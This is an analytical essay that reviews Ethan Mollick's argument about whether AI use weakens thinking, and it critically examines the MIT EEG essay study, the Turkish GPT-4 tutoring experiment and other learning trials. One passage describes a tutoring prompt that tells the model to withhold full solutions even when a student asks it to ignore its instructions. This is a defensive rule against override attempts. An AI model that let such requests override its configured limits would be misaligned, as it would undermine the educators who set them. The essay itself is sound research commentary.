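# Ethan Mollick's "Against 'Brain Damage'" and the evidence on how AI affects thinking

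## What Mollick's essay answers and what it argues

*Against "Brain Damage"* is an essay by Ethan Mollick on whether using AI weakens people's thinking. He published it on 7 July 2025 in One Useful Thing, his newsletter on AI research for a general audience. Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, which lists work, entrepreneurship and education as the areas in which he studies AI's effects. Penguin, which publishes his second book on AI, *Co-Existence* (2026), says the newsletter has more than 400,000 subscribers.

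Mollick argues that AI does not injure the brain, but that it can make people worse at thinking, or stop them from getting better, depending on how they use it.

### The study and its headlines

Mollick opens by saying that people increasingly ask him whether AI damages their brains. He traces part of the worry to a misreading of one paper, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Nataliya Kosmyna, a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab, and seven co-authors posted it as a preprint on 10 June 2025, before peer review. They had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded electrical signals from their scalps as they wrote. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest links between signals and had trouble quoting their own essays.

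A week later Time ran Chow's *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (2025). The Hill, a Washington news outlet, ran the headline *ChatGPT use linked to cognitive decline*, and the British technology publication Computing ran *ChatGPT is making you dumber*. On 2 July The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI rewiring our minds?* (2025) reported that headlines about AI making people stupid and lazy had gone viral. None of the first three headlines contains the words "brain damage", but "cognitive decline" comes close. Doctors use that phrase for the loss of memory and reasoning in old age and dementia, and a reader who sees it next to "MIT research" could easily think the researchers had found an injury.

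The researchers objected as well. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answered "No!" to the question of whether language models make people "dumber", and asked writers, especially journalists, to avoid "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". Further down, they added "brain damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". Their request predates Mollick's essay, since Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted it on his blog on 21 June, where he said the paper had attracted "a lot of low quality coverage". Kosmyna also told a Nature reporter, in a story republished by Scientific American as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study showed "no stupidity, no brain on vacation" and could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term. So Mollick and the MIT team reject the same wording, and he is criticizing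 the coverage more than the paper.

Still, the team made alarming coverage easy to write. Kosmyna and colleagues warn of "potential cognitive costs" in their abstract and report that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", a phrase that several outlets copied. Kosmyna told Chow that she had released the paper early because she feared some policymaker would soon propose a "GPT kindergarten", and that "developing brains are at the highest risk". The MIT Media Lab later celebrated the attention in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, which listed Time and The Hill among the outlets and did not object to their headlines.

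"Your Brain on ChatGPT" does warn of a lasting harm, which it calls cognitive debt. People who use AI save effort now but may become worse at thinking independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary, the long-term effects could include less creativity and greater openness to manipulation. Mollick shares some of this worry but proposes a different remedy. Kosmyna asked for legislation, tests of AI tools before they are introduced, and education in how to use them. Mollick writes mostly for individual users and offers them habits and prompts.

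### What people lose when they hand work to a tool

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task, such as remembering, calculating or composing, to a tool. Writing a shopping list is offloading, and so is asking a chatbot for an essay. In his One Useful Thing essay, Mollick uses old examples. Plato thought that writing would undermine wisdom, a complaint he gives to Socrates in the *Phaedrus*. When mobile phones arrived, some people worried that not having to remember telephone numbers would make everyone dumber. Calculators took over arithmetic, a loss Mollick says "we rarely mourn".

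Mollick accepts that past fears about technology were partly right. He first cites phone numbers as an example of an exaggerated fear, but a paragraph later he treats them as a real loss, because people with phones can't recall numbers as well as they used to. "When we outsource our thinking," he concedes, "we really do lose something." The two uses are compatible because, on his account, phones weakened one specific skill but not intelligence in general.

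AI is a harder case than the phone because it can be used for more kinds of thinking. A calculator only does arithmetic, and its owner still decides what to calculate. AI is what Mollick calls a "general purpose intellectual technology", so people can offload a great deal of their thinking to it, and losses that would each be trivial might add up. Michael Gerlich, a professor at SBS Swiss Business School who surveyed more than 600 people in the United Kingdom about AI and critical thinking, made a stronger claim to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said that people used to offload simple data, but with chatbots they offload the critical thinking itself.

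Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, offered the same newspaper a more relaxed interpretation. He suggested that participants who put little effort into an experimenter's essay may have had better things to think about. In what he calls "cognitive spillover," people discard some information, which frees capacity for something more ambitious. Gerlich and Gilbert could both be right about the essay writers' effort and still disagree about whether it matters. That depends on what people do with the effort they save, and the examples of phones and calculators don't settle the question.

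Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton have since proposed keeping "offloading" for the milder cases. As Osmani (2026) explains their distinction in *Cognitive Surrender*, a person who offloads still judges whether the answer makes sense and steps in when it doesn't, while a person who surrenders never forms a view of their own and so has nothing to check the answer against. Mollick uses "outsource" for both, but most of what worries him looks like surrender.

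### Performance with the tool and performance without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does it once the AI is gone. It is the better measure of learning, and it shows whether the person has lost a skill through offloading. The two kinds of performance can move in opposite directions, as some invented numbers show.

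Suppose on Monday Mira and Jon can each solve 10 of 20 equations without help. Both practise that week. Mira uses a chatbot and gets 18 of 20 homework problems right, while Jon works alone and gets 12. On Friday they sit a test of 20 equations with no tools, and Mira solves 11 while Jon solves 14.

Someone who saw only the homework would conclude that the chatbot helped Mira get six more answers right, while someone who saw only the Friday test would conclude that it led her to get three fewer right. Both results are real, and which one matters depends on what Mira needs algebra for. Her homework score of 18 is the relevant one if she will always have the chatbot when she needs to solve an equation, but her test score of 11 is if she needs algebra to follow next year's physics course or to notice when the chatbot has made a mistake.

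Mira's score rose from 10 to 11, so she fell short only in comparison with Jon. To show a decline, in the sense of The Hill's headline, she would have had to score below 10. Learning less than one could have is still a problem, and Mollick treats it as one when he describes Turkish pupils who did homework with plain GPT-4 and then scored lower in the exam than classmates who had not used it. But a missed gain is not damage, though writers still confuse the two. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) reported an experiment on unaided performance, in which people struggled with mathematics problems after the researchers took an AI assistant away.

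The mathematical model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) is based on the same distinction. One variable represents what a person can reason out and verify without AI. Another, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of demanding steps the person hands over to AI. Someone who uses AI only as a tutor or checker, and still does the reasoning, scores 0 on the second variable no matter how many hours they use it. This is close to a mathematical version of Mollick's view, but the model assumes the difference between the two kinds of use, so it can't count as evidence for it. The term "cognitive debt" also has a narrower meaning in this model than in the MIT paper. Here it means AI-assisted output that a person could not reproduce, check or correct alone.

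### The argument step by step

Mollick does not number his premises, but the essay comes apart fairly cleanly into five steps:

1. AI does no literal damage to the brain.
2. People who hand a mental task to a tool lose some of their own ability at that task.
3. For plenty of work this loss is unimportant. It becomes important where the effort itself produces the benefit, as when people learn, develop ideas or work things out in a group.
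4. In each of those areas people can use AI in a way that removes the effort or in a way that keeps it.
5. So the manner of use decides whether AI helps or hurts, and people who want to keep the human part of their work should "think first, write first, meet first".

Mollick offers very little argument for the first step. He describes the MIT study and adds that there was, "of course, no brain damage". The study did not look for injury, so it could not have ruled it out. His case rests on the absence of any evidence for damage. That seems enough to dismiss the question people were asking him, though The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that same month that nobody had yet completed a long-term study of AI's cognitive effects.

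Mollick thinks the danger is least surprising in learning. A student who asks for guidance on a homework problem will often get the solution, because AI companies train their models to be helpful and answer questions. The student then skips the sometimes unpleasant effort that learning requires. But Mollick also cites experiments in Nigeria, at Harvard and elsewhere in which students learned more with AI, usually with a teacher's guidance or a prompt that made the model act as a tutor. He concludes that "how you use AI, rather than use of AI at all" determines the effect on learning, and he applies the same idea to the other two areas.

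On creativity, Mollick notes that GPT-4, already an old model when he wrote, beat most people on standard tests, though he calls the tests flawed. Yet anyone who asks AI for many ideas keeps getting the same themes: virtual reality, blockchain, the environment and AI itself. People who see such suggestions early may find it hard to think beyond them, an effect called anchoring. They may also feel that the ideas aren't theirs and stop trying. He makes a similar argument about writing, since many writers find out what they think by drafting.

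With groups, Mollick worries about meetings that people skip because AI will summarize them. If everyone only reads the transcript, no exchange takes place, and he calls the result "a form of organizational brain damage", using the phrase he objects to. He would rather have AI support the discussion. One of his prompts has it produce customized tarot cards halfway through a meeting to prod the participants, and he also suggests using it as a devil's advocate or to identify who hasn't had a say.

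Mollick's argument is compatible with giving some work to AI, as he does himself. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he tells readers that he writes every post himself and asks AI for feedback only once he has a complete draft. But for *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), he had an AI system do the research, graphing and layout for a set of charts. He estimates that it finished in minutes what would have taken him hours, and it also corrected his count of the months in the title. He evidently thinks it is fine to hand off chart-making but important to do his own drafting.

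Experiments could in principle disprove several of Mollick's claims. These include the claims that pupils who get answers from a chatbot learn less than pupils who work alone, that a tutoring prompt removes the difference, that AI's ideas resemble one another, and that seeing those ideas first narrows what people come up with. But deciding which abilities deserve protection is a value judgment, so someone who thinks writing is as dispensable as long division isn't making a factual error.

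Mollick's advice to "think first, write first, meet first" assumes that people do better if they work on a problem themselves before they turn to AI. He introduces it with "the research gives us a clear answer", which makes the rule sound more like a finding than it is. His support is uneven. On learning, he cites controlled experiments. On creativity, he cites studies of the ideas that people and AI produce, but defends the order of work by analogy with group brainstorming, where people do best when they think individually first. On meetings, he cites no experiments and asks for "many more".

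Mollick's ending is also somewhat at odds with his account of learning. He closes by calling the fear of brain damage "a fear of our own laziness" and telling readers that their thinking is up to them. But earlier he writes that the harm comes "even when students have good intentions", because chatbots do the work for them by default. If that is right, willpower is only part of the remedy, and a lot depends on whoever sets up the tool, whether that is the company that trains the model, the teacher who writes the prompt, or the parent who asks for an explanation instead of an answer.

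## What the MIT essay-writing study measured and what it can support

Mollick objects to how the press read "Your Brain on ChatGPT", but he also relies on the study to argue that AI can weaken learning and creativity. The study only partly supports him. It provides reasonable evidence that people who write with ChatGPT do less of the mental work while they write, and that they remember less of the wording unless they expect to be asked about it. Its evidence for "cognitive debt", or lasting harm, comes from one session with 18 people, and lack of practice could explain much of that result.

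### How the study worked

The researchers assigned 54 participants from several neighboring universities to three groups of 18, which used ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, then its standard model), a web search engine or no tools. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions. In each session, they had 20 minutes to write an essay on a prompt from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, while a 32-electrode headset recorded electrical signals from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers then interviewed them, asking whether they could quote a sentence from the essay, whether it felt like their own work and whether they were satisfied with it. English teachers and a purpose-built AI judge scored the essays.

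Eighteen people took part in an optional fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the no-tools group. The former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and the others wrote with ChatGPT for the first time in the study. Each person went back to a topic from an earlier session.

The recordings from sessions 1 to 3 were made while people had their tool, so they can show how ChatGPT changes the process of writing an essay, but not what happens to a person's own ability afterwards. Cognitive debt is a claim about that later ability, so it depends almost entirely on session 4.

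The setting also limits how far the results generalize. Participants complained about the time limit, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more than they would have at home. The stakes were also low, as sceptics pointed out in The Washington Post's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?*, since nobody's college place depended on the essay. Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the stages of the task, such as coming up with ideas and writing them down. Arguing with ChatGPT about a thesis and then writing every sentence alone is very different from pasting in a finished essay, but an average over the ChatGPT group combines the two.

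### What the connectivity numbers mean

An EEG electrode measures the combined voltage of many brain cells. The signal rises and falls at several speeds at once, and researchers sort these speeds into frequency bands, such as theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30).

Connectivity is a statistic calculated from those signals. For example, a model predicts the next reading at an electrode on the front of the head from that electrode's past readings. If adding past readings from an electrode at the back improves the prediction, the analysis counts a directed connection from back to front. The MIT team used a method from this family, the dynamic directed transfer function, which models all the electrodes together and gives a separate result for each frequency band. With 32 electrodes, there are 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs to compare in each band.

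The no-tools group had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, the search group came next, and the ChatGPT group had the weakest. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025), a Boston public radio station, that the team had measured "how much data flow was happening" in participants' brains. That description slightly overstates what connectivity shows, because two electrodes can have related signals when both pick up a third source, with nothing passing between the two places.

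A difference between the groups was to be expected, because a person who composes an essay has to plan it, find the words and keep track of the argument, while a person who edits ChatGPT's draft can skip much of this. The Nature reporter whose story Scientific American republished called the main result "unsurprising". But in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) suggest that weaker connectivity could come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or low motivation rather than less thinking. They praise the project and its dataset but object to much of the analysis.

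Stanković and colleagues also object to how the MIT team counted connections. A "significant connection" in the study is a pair of electrodes whose coupling was significantly stronger in one group than in another. The count therefore measures how often one group beat the other, not how much connectivity either had. Suppose the no-tools group is slightly ahead on 60 pairs and the ChatGPT group is far ahead on 20. The count favours the no-tools group by three to one, though total coupling could easily be higher in the ChatGPT group. Stanković and colleagues also point out that the ranking isn't consistent across frequencies. By the study's own count, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the no-tools group in the beta band, and it had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands.

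Later writers have sometimes made the result sound more precise than it was. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for chatbot users, describes weaker connectivity across "memory, attention, and executive networks". Scalp electrodes are poor at locating activity deep in the brain, and Kosmyna and colleagues name the hippocampus, which is essential to forming memories, as one area where they could not locate activity precisely. They plan to use brain scans next.

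Other teams have recorded the brain activity of ChatGPT users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *What the Studies Say About How AI Affects Your Brain* describes a "small but growing number" of such studies, and suggests that brain measurements may be more reliable than surveys or tests of behaviour. This seems backwards for Mollick's question, since the direct check is a test of unaided performance. An EEG recording can help explain the result of such a test but can't replace the test.

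### Who could quote their own essay

The memory result needs less interpretation. After each session the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. This is how many of the 18 people in each group failed to do it correctly:

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| Search engine | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| No tools | 2 | 2 | 2 |

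The widely repeated figure of 83% also comes from session 1. It is the share of ChatGPT users (15 of 18) who reported trouble quoting from their essay, though none of the 18 quoted it correctly.

In session 1, nobody knew they would be asked to quote from their essays. By session 2 everyone did, and 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users could quote correctly. They may have read the text more carefully, written more of it themselves or simply memorised a line, but in any case ChatGPT had not left them unable to remember an essay. The gaps between the ChatGPT and no-tools groups in sessions 2 and 3 could also be due to chance. A Fisher exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives p-values of about 0.66 for session 2 and 0.23 for session 3, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for session 1 is far below 0.05.

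The study found a large effect on what people remembered without trying to. That matters because in ordinary life people are rarely told in advance what they will need to remember. But quoting is a narrow test of memory. Someone who can't quote an essay may still be able to explain its argument, which most teachers would care about more. The team asked participants about their arguments, but Stanković and colleagues found no results from that question in the preprint.

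If cognitive debt grew with the amount of outside help, people who used a search engine should have had more trouble than people with no tools, but they had almost none. With 18 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference, though the two groups' counts were almost identical. A simpler explanation is that search users looked things up and then wrote their own sentences, and people remember sentences they have written. That fits Mollick's view that how people use a tool matters, although the study didn't set out to test it.

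### The switch in session 4

The former ChatGPT users had weaker alpha and beta connectivity when they wrote unaided, which Kosmyna and colleagues describe as "under-engagement". The result depends on which of the no-tools group's sessions is used for comparison, because these nine people had weaker connectivity than that group had in its later sessions but stronger connectivity than it had in its first.

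After three sessions with ChatGPT, participants who then wrote without it were above people writing unaided for the first time, and below only people who had already written at least one essay without help. If ChatGPT had worn down their ability to engage with an essay, one would expect them to fall below people writing their first unaided essay too. Vitomir Kovanovic, an education researcher in Australia, made this argument in The Conversation in 2025. The no-tools group had three sessions to get used to writing unaided under these conditions, while the former ChatGPT users had only one.

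Researchers could find out by giving the former ChatGPT users two more unaided sessions. If their connectivity rose as the no-tools group's had, practice would explain the gap. If it stayed low, the idea of a debt would look much stronger.

The practice explanation has a weakness too, because the former ChatGPT users were also returning to a familiar topic. This might have raised their connectivity by giving them something to build on, or lowered it by making the work easier. Stanković and colleagues recommend a control group that returns to an old topic with the same tool as before. Without one, we can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic. I still favor practice over cognitive debt as the explanation, since it needs no new mechanism.

 

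Missed practice is a real cost too, but people can make it up by practising.

The memory result from session 4 is less reliable, because the June 2025 preprint contradicts itself. Stanković and colleagues point out that the results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, while the discussion section reports the opposite. The abstract matches the discussion, reporting "higher memory recall" for the people who had switched to ChatGPT.

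If the results section is correct, people who wrote unaided remembered their sentences better than people who were using ChatGPT, whatever they had done in earlier sessions. That would repeat the finding from session 1 and count against a lasting memory problem. If the discussion is correct, people who had relied on ChatGPT went on forgetting their essays even when they wrote every word themselves, which would be the most worrying result in the study. Until the authors settle which version is correct, neither side should use the result. Kosmyna and colleagues keep the closing sentences of the abstract unchanged in a record of the paper dated 31 December 2025.

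The nine people who made the opposite switch have attracted attention because they wrote unaided before they used AI. With ChatGPT they showed widespread activity toward the back of the head and in the prefrontal area, similar to the search group, and the team thinks visual processing probably accounts for some of it. So writing with ChatGPT doesn't always go with low connectivity. But this doesn't establish that Mollick is right to advise working alone first, because these nine were also using ChatGPT for the first time in the study and already knew their topic. They had also written three whole essays over months before the switch, which is much more work than jotting down some ideas before opening a chat window.

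### Sample size and statistics

Kosmyna and colleagues call their study preliminary, and the first limitation they list is the limited number of participants. Stanković and colleagues estimated that the study needed about 159 people, almost three times as many as took part. That number would give it a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between three groups measured four times.

A 95% chance is a demanding target, and many researchers settle for 80%, which takes roughly 100 people on otherwise identical assumptions. The study had 54, which gives only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Small studies miss real effects, and the effects they do find tend to look bigger than they are. For certain essay topics, the team interpreted patterns from only two to four essays per group.

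The number of comparisons is a separate problem. According to the commentary, the MIT team appears to have run as many as 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between groups, on pairs of electrodes. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if the groups did not differ. The team reports correcting for this with the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. But they say they applied it "when multiple comparisons were involved", without specifying which tests that covers or what rate they allowed. The connectivity results may well survive a proper correction, but the preprint doesn't give enough detail to tell.

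Stanković and colleagues also accuse the team of emphasising the findings that fit its hypothesis. Their clearest example is that the discussion section reports higher satisfaction in the no-tools group, yet in session 1 that group was less satisfied than the other two, and it never caught up with the search group. Other problems look more like carelessness. One figure includes a group that switched from no tools to a search engine, which doesn't match the design, and the preprint doesn't explain why 55 people completed the experiment but only 54 appear in the analysis.

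These objections don't affect the quoting result from session 1, because the difference of 18 failures to 2 is too large. They considerably undermine the finer claims about which connections weakened in which frequency band. The critics' preferred explanation, that the groups differed more in attention than in ability to learn, is also untested, because the study didn't measure either separately.

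Peer review might have caught some of these errors. The authors said in their FAQ that it had begun, but *PAUSE*, from September 2026, still lists the study as a preprint.

### How accurate Mollick's summary is

Mollick describes the study in five sentences in One Useful Thing. He correctly reports the three conditions and the number of former ChatGPT users in session 4, and he is right that the study was small and that the coverage was more dramatic than the findings. His statement that ChatGPT users "were less engaged and remembered less" is fair as shorthand, if "engaged" refers to the EEG result and "remembered" refers to quoting a sentence in session 1.

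Mollick's account of session 4 is weaker. The team spread all four sessions over four months, with no long break after which an effect could have persisted. But he writes that session 4 took place "four months later", which sounds as if people stopped using ChatGPT, waited four months and still showed an effect.

Mollick then writes that the former ChatGPT users "performed worse" than the people who had started without AI. This is misleading on the most natural reading of "performed", because Kosmyna and colleagues report that the essays these nine people wrote in session 4 received high scores. His claim probably comes from the study's project page, where Kosmyna and colleagues write that over the four sessions the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". Mollick does mention that the comparison group was using AI by then, but that makes the results harder to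 compare, because one group wrote alone and the other had ChatGPT's help.

"Less EEG activity" is also imprecise. The team compared connectivity but did not examine changes in spectral power (the strength of the signal in each frequency band), which is closer to what most readers would take "activity" to mean.

Mollick returns to the study twice more. In his section on learning, he writes that it "showed" how getting answers from AI short-circuits the effort that creates learning. The study gives some support to the claim about effort. But the researchers did not test whether participants learned about the essay topics or became better writers, so evidence for the link to learning has to come from other experiments.

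In discussing creativity, Mollick cites the finding that people feel less ownership of AI-generated ideas and infers that they will disengage from coming up with ideas. The ChatGPT group did report the least ownership. But the interviewers asked about authorship, and Stanković and colleagues note that the answers may simply reflect how much of the essay each person had written. If ChatGPT wrote half of someone's essay, that person is right to claim only the other half. The study has no data on whether that person will put less effort into the next idea.

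## When AI help reduces learning and when tutoring design prevents it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a chatbot can raise students' performance while they use it but lower their performance when they work without it. The study, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, took place at a high school in Turkey and compared plain GPT-4 with a version built to tutor. Mollick uses it to support both his warning about AI and his remedy. It supports the warning well. For the remedy, it shows that a carefully built tutor can avoid the harm, but not that students learn more from the tutor than from a textbook.

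### The Turkish experiment

In autumn 2023 the team ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions in each of about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and students worked through practice problems, then took a test without books or laptops. Each test problem closely resembled a practice problem, so anyone who had really solved the practice problem had a good chance on the test.

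The team assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only in the resources they had during the practice period. The control group had its textbook and notes. The GPT Base group could also use a plain chat interface to GPT-4. The GPT Tutor group used the same model, but its prompt included instructions to give hints and teachers' notes on every problem.

During practice, GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the control group and GPT Tutor students 127% higher. On the test, GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, and GPT Tutor students scored about the same. These percentages look large partly because the scores were low. On a 100-point scale, the regression results in the working paper, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, come to:

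| Group | Practice score | Test score, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 17% loss is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread that lets researchers compare different tests. The figures for the two AI groups adjust for students' earlier grades and a few other differences. A simpler comparison, which the team registered in advance, gives a gap of 3.5 points, or about 11% of the control group's score. Both gaps are statistically significant, so the harm is probably real, but the widely cited 17% is the larger of two reasonable estimates.

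The students practised with GPT-4 in class, with a teacher present, and then did worse on a test at the end of the same session. Mollick wrongly calls the practice "homework" and the test their "final exam". (The working paper's appendix also once calls the test the "final exam", which may explain that mistake.) The experiment didn't measure whether the loss lasted until the end of the course, as a real final exam would have. The test did count toward students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

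### How copying replaces practice

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". A student who gets stuck asks GPT-4 for the answer and copies it down. This raises the practice score, but the student hasn't had to recall the method, try it and find out where it goes wrong, which was the point of practising. The student has therefore barely used the method when a similar problem appears on the test.

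The chat logs fit this account. In the first session, 38% of the opening messages to GPT Base repeated the text of the question, 29% asked for the answer, and only 8% asked for help. Students adapted to GPT Tutor, which would not give solutions, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempt at the problem.

A rival explanation is that students learned wrong methods from GPT-4's mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If students had learned wrong methods from it, they should have done especially badly on test problems where GPT-4 had tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. The team found no sign of this, although the faulty reasoning did lower practice scores. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though students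 should have found them easier to catch, which suggests that many students weren't checking what they copied. However, arithmetic errors also went with somewhat lower test scores, at a level just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A later experiment largely avoided the problem of wrong answers by giving the AI the correct solutions in advance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a series of fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

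That gap probably overstates the effect. The team had excluded people who got fewer than three of the first twelve problems right, which removed weak participants from the control group, while weak participants with AI could stay in by copying. In a second experiment, the team screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. The AI group still did worse after about 15 minutes with a model that had the right answers, so better models won't solve the problem by themselves and may make copying more tempting.

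Students may also not notice that they have learned less. In Turkey, GPT Base students rated their learning and test performance about as highly as the control group did. GPT Tutor students rated their test performance higher than the control group rated its own, but they had not done better. These results support Mollick's broader point, though his statement that students "thought they learned a lot" from ChatGPT goes a little further than the survey.

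Something similar happens with programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that those with AI scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had delegated the coding. In their own experiment, Oertel and her co-authors had 35 people write one program alone and another with a chatbot, then search both for bugs the researchers had planted. On average, people found 11% more bugs in the code they had written themselves and worked 20% faster on it. Both studies are small, and neither shows what happens after months of work with AI.

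In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer period, using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students, relative to graph problems. Time spent did not fall on supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use a chatbot.

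The students' answers on supervised tests got worse, though. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 80% right, that would lower the odds from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the same result as a drop from about 80% to about 60%, which would be a much larger fall in the odds.

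The researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI. The estimate also rests on only 6,698 answers, so the true fall on supervised tests could be anywhere from about 2% to 44%. But the odds of a correct answer on unsupervised tests rose over the same period. Chatbot use would push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions, and it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student population that would do the same.

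### What it takes to make a chatbot tutor

Mollick advises students to use a specialized tutoring prompt. The Turkish experiment shows that telling a chatbot to be a tutor isn't enough, and that the prompt that prevented the harm took a lot of work. GPT Base was told to tutor students, but it was also told to follow their instructions carefully, and many students told it to give them the answer.

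GPT Tutor's instructions told the model to ask for the student's own work first, to reveal as little as possible, and never to provide the full solution, even if the student asked it to ignore its instructions. They also included material that teachers had prepared for every practice problem, with the correct solution, likely mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. A general tutoring prompt used at home has the rules about hints but no answer key, and the student can always open a new chat without the rules. Because GPT Tutor combined hints with an answer key, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

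Even with all this preparation, GPT Tutor produced no measured gain in learning. Students who used it scored 0.4 points below the control group, with a margin of error from about 3 points below to 2 points above, so a large benefit on this test is unlikely. Mollick correctly says that the better prompt "eliminated the drop", but he wrongly includes this result at the end of a list of studies in which AI improved learning.

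Liu and colleagues found something similar among people who said they used the AI for hints or clarification. They solved 76% of the final problems, almost the same as the control group's 77%, while people who used it mainly for answers solved 65%. Participants chose how to use the AI, however, and their choice may reflect how capable or motivated they were. People who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, far more than the control group, even though both had worked alone. The pretest had not picked up that difference, so it could also have missed one between the people who wanted hints and those who wanted answers.

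Experiments that assign people to different ways of using AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identify six, including the Turkish one. In four, students who were steered toward learning later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on tests than students who used the same AI tool without the steering. The methods included GPT Tutor's restrictions, written guidance and a requirement to take notes. In one of the other two experiments, a tutor that guided students through the work did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance reduced how often students pasted in questions but did not raise their exam scores.

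Steering usually helps compared with unguided AI use. In Turkey, though, students using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those using GPT Base, which only brought them level with the control group. Chatbot companies now offer study modes that also guide students instead of giving them answers. None of the six experiments tested any of these modes, so the evidence for them is indirect. The modes also lack the teachers' answer keys that GPT Tutor had, and students can switch them off.

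### The positive studies Mollick cites

Mollick's main example of AI improving learning is a World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers offered after-school English sessions to students aged about 15 at nine Benin City schools, and held a lottery among those interested. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task.

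The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the losers on the final test. Part of that test covered AI and digital skills, which the losers had little reason to know about. On English alone, the gain was about 0.24. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. Mollick quotes a claim that the effect was more than twice that of "some of the most effective interventions in education". The paper makes a more modest claim about language learning, placing the gain near the 70th percentile of trials in low- and middle-income countries.

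The study's main weakness, as Mollick acknowledges, is that students who lost the lottery got no program. The winners had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and the same time with a teacher and a workbook might have helped as much. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, though De Simone and colleagues found that the gain held up in statistical checks for the missing students. They adapted some of their prompts from earlier work by Mollick and Lilach Mollick. Mollick tells his readers that education studies have used his tutoring prompt, but does not link that prompt to this study.

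Mollick's summary of the Stanford study is less accurate. He writes that use of ChatGPT in a huge programming class "led to increased exam grades". In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), Nie, Chandak and colleagues offered a GPT-4 chat tool to 60% of the 5,831 active students in a free online course. Among students who took the optional exam, those with access averaged 87.0 and those without averaged 86.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

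The larger gain that Nie and colleagues report, about 6.9 points, is an estimate for the 14% of students who used the tool when offered it. They couldn't compare these students directly with everyone else, because people who try an optional tool tend to be keener. So they assumed that the offer affected exam scores only through use of the tool, and attributed the small difference in scores between students who were and weren't offered it to the few who used it. The result was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run. Mollick leaves out a clearer finding, that the offer reduced the share of students who took the exam from 48.4% to 44.1%. The tool may have helped some of its users, but the offer also seems to have discouraged some students from continuing the course.

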